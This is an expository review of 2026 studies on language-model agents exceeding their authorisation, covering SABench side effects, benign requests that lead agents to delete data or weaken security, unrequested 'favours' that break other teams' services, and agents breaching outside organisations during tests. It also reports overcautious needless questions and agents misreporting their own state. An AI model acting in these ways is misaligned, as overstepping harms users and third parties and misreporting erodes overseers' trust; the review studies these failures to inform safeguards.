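The models behind language-model agents first learn to predict human text and then learn from rewards, often with a KL penalty. These agents are therefore a loose test of a mixture of the two designs, not of a pure imitator or a pure reward-seeker under an impact penalty. The test is loose because human text is only a partial record of how people behave at work, and the later training may teach caution directly.

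### Completing the task and overstepping it

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes the user has authorised. A program records every change the agent makes and counts any that isn't on the list as an unauthorised side effect. The only exception is marking an email as read while dealing with it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and then commented on a linked support ticket without being asked.

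Each model attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the runs had an unauthorised side effect. In about half of those runs, someone outside the workspace could see the side effect, for example because the agent had emailed a customer.

The models did worst on ambiguous requests. For example, if a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan and Alice has sent two with the same subject, the agent should ask which one. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. On clear requests, the rate of unauthorised side effects was 8.4%.

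The paper also reports that 12.8% of successful runs had unauthorised side effects, but this figure includes ambiguous tasks, which SABench always counts as completed, whatever the agent does. On the clear tasks alone, 4.1% of successful runs had a side effect.

The rate of side effects ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Competence doesn't fully explain the difference. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, 87.6% and 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 had side effects in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Some of the caution was excessive, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped to ask a needless question on 17.3% of the clear tasks, more often than any other model.

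A second benchmark gave similar results. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Four models, run in 24 configurations, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues also compared matched tasks and found that agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't. A person who sometimes overstepped in small ways would presumably do so far less often when the consequences were serious, but the agents' rate was only slightly lower.

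Most of this behaviour seems avoidable. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that each offer a tempting unauthorised shortcut and a permitted route. They observed at least one clean success on 86% of the tasks.

### Harm from harmless requests

An unauthorised change may do no damage. Two other studies looked for requests that are innocent but lead an agent to do harm.

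Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, started with ordinary computer tasks. One language model reworded a request slightly, and an agent carried it out. The system then used the result to reword the request again, repeating this up to ten times or until the agent did something harmful. The requests had to remain realistic and could not ask for the harm. In one example, an agent setting up a restricted account turned on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack.

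For Claude 4.5 Haiku, this search found a harmful wording from up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. The original wording of each of these tasks had caused no harm in five runs. The percentages measure how often a determined search succeeds, not how often users would run into harm. People who checked some of the cases that the automatic judge had flagged confirmed about 80% of them.

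Wordings that led one model to cause harm sometimes led others to as well. Jones and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 requests that people had checked, and each agent got each request three times. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests led to harm at least once. Vague requests to clean up, for example, led agents to delete too much. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably preserve data or limit the scope of their changes unless told to.

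Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, used a similar search to study coding tasks in which an agent succeeds but also causes harm. Each task has one hidden test for whether the agent did the job and another for a particular kind of harm. In one task, a script must add the contents of one file to another without adding them again if it is rerun. The agent meets this condition by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change.

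Four leading agents completed an average of 95.1% of the 150 tasks. They completed the task but caused the harm in 58.2% of all cases, and completed it without the harm in only 37.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of harmful success, at 50.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, at 72.0%.

These rates are not typical either, because every task in the set had already led some weaker agent to cause the harm. People who checked a sample of 25 tasks rejected 16% as invalid, for instance because a user might accept the supposed harm. Still, the results show that stronger agents often cause the same harm as the weaker ones used to find the tasks, and that a user who checks only whether the job is done would miss it.

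A simple impact penalty on changed files would have applied to the emptied file, but also to every file the task required the agent to change, so the designer would still have had to choose λ.

### A penalty for breaking other people's work

Few studies have tested penalties on language-model agents. Overman and Bayati applied their penalty, which is related to AUP, each time the system chose an action. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) instead told the agents about a penalty and left them to take it into account.

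In the main experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, two agents, Alice and Bob, work on the same codebase. They have separate tasks and no shared reward. Alice needs a change to a file that only Bob can edit. The rules require such requests to go to a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. If Bob makes the change anyway, the researchers call it a favour. Bob has permission to edit the file, so no access control stops him.

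Across four models, 58.8% of runs included at least one favour. Some tasks were set up so that the obvious change would break a service belonging to another team, which had no agent present. A more careful change would have given Alice what she needed without breaking anything. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours harmed the absent team.

The researchers tested a penalty on one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, running 200 tasks with traps in each condition. Agents normally earned 10 points for each test their work passed. Under the penalty, they also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and received a running record of these losses. In two other conditions, they lost no points but received a report on the failures. The basic report named the files responsible, and the detailed one identified the exact change. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

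| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Basic report | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Detailed report | 174 | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, the share of tasks in which Bob did a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. Harmful favours fell by half and harmless ones became more common, so the penalty didn't reduce harm only by making Bob help less often. In one task without the penalty, Bob lengthened a code from eight characters to ten for every service that used it. With the penalty, he added an optional length for Alice's service and left the others unchanged. But the penalty also prevented some harmless help. In another task, Bob said he had no objection to a safe change but didn't make it, although he had made it without the penalty.

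The detailed report reduced harm about as much as the penalty did, and Bob did more favours. Agents under the penalty also learned when tests had failed, so this experiment can't separate the effect of losing points from the effect of learning about the damage. Much of the harm may have come from ignorance, which a larger λ would not fix.

The experiment also doesn't answer the main question about impact measures, which is whether a general measure, such as relative reachability, would detect this kind of damage. Its penalty instead counted failures on tests that the researchers had written to represent what the absent teams needed. The agents were not trained under the penalty, so the results show only how a model responds to a scoring rule it has read.

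Choudhury and colleagues also tried plain rules. When they told agents to take requests only to the reviewer, Alice stopped asking Bob directly. But Bob could still see her requests in a shared channel, and he did favours on 61% of tasks. This resembles the subagent loophole, because limiting what one agent does doesn't stop another from acting for it. A rule against changes that an agent's own task didn't need stopped the favours completely, but Alice then finished none of her tasks because the reviewer was still absent. In a smaller test where the reviewer was always available, there were no favours and Alice finished 93% of her tasks.

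### Whether human restraint carries over

If training on human text gave agents human restraint, they should ask for help about as often as people do. Three people worked through 29 SABench tasks, choosing from a menu that included asking first, and they mostly asked when a task was ambiguous. The models failed to ask in more than a third of runs on ambiguous tasks. Three people are too few for a firm conclusion, and listing the option to ask may have encouraged them to choose it.

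Written records may also be a poor source of this kind of restraint. An archive of emails shows the message someone sent, but not that they walked across the office first to check which file their colleague wanted.

The differences between models suggest that learning from human text doesn't by itself determine how often a model causes side effects. All the models tested learned from human text, yet their rates of unauthorised side effects on SABench varied 4.7-fold. In the tests of favours, Claude Sonnet 5.5 harmed the absent team in at most 1.4% of its favours on tasks with traps, while the rates for the other three models ranged from 25% to 75%. These studies don't show whether the differences come from the original text, the training with rewards or something else.

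Two studies of small models help separate the effects of the training stages. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) followed a seven-billion-parameter model as it learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. Its reward rose steadily, but so did the rate at which it tried to use missing or irrelevant tools. This shows that reward training can make a model act too readily, although the fault is different from a side effect and the model had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment.

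Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small models to copy careful behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before deleting anything, using examples generated by a program rather than by people. Copying good examples taught the models to be careful, and further training against bad examples added nothing. However, the care carried over only partly to new tools. If a model never saw a label describing what a tool did, it tended to associate asking with the names of particular tools. A model that has learned to ask before deleting a calendar event may therefore cancel an order without asking.

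In several incidents in 2026, agents affected outside systems while taking a test or doing a task. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

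The incidents show that human-like training does not reliably keep an agent within its assignment. They provide little evidence about how often it fails, and none about how a pure imitator would have behaved.

### Is "unauthorised" a better standard than "high impact"?

A rule against unauthorised actions avoids some of the main difficulties with impact penalties. Nobody gave the delivery robot permission to seize the doors and lifts, so it may not do so, however large the reward and whatever the value of λ. Nor may it read the payroll list over the loudspeakers, even if no object moves. Applying the rule also doesn't require predicting how the building would have fared without the robot.

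The standard also catches faults that a measure of harm would miss. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to suggest emails she could delete. The agent deletes some itself. They turn out to be promotions, so she loses nothing of value, but she can no longer trust the agent to leave such decisions to her.

People often, but not always, agree about what a user has authorised. In a check of SABench, three people judged 106 possible changes without knowing how the benchmark had classified them. For 78, a majority gave a definite answer, which matched the benchmark's in 72 cases. The other 28 had no clear majority. The rate of side effects also depends on how strictly side effects are defined. It falls from 15.2% to 13.3% if agents may make extra changes to an item the user has authorised them to change, and to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the workspace count.

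Someone also has to decide what each request authorises. SABench includes a list for every task, but a user who types one sentence to an agent will not write one. The agent must then work out what the user would have wanted, which is part of the problem that impact penalties were meant to avoid. The problem is narrower here, because the agent needs to know only what this user has permitted for this task.

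An agent can also do harm through an action it is permitted to take, as Bob did when he edited the file and broke another team's service. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes experiments in which agents on a shared system could do more than their users had delegated to them. They overstepped only when the unauthorised option appeared in a list of possible actions. A competitive goal led them to overstep, and a stated payoff made it more common. Controls outside the model removed the harm from overstepping, but agents could still do harm within their scope by misreporting their own state.

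The standard also treats a stray comment on a ticket and an email to the wrong customer as the same kind of fault. An agent that asked about every doubtful action would be safe but slow. SABench's researchers told three models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the workspace or changing something the user hadn't named. This cut unauthorised side effects by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, probably partly because nobody was there to answer the agents' questions.

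A measure of impact could help an agent decide which questions are worth asking. Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool by whether its effects can be undone, and require confirmation before the agent uses one whose effects can't. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. An agent could likewise ask before taking an action with a large impact penalty, as Lindner and colleagues suggested.
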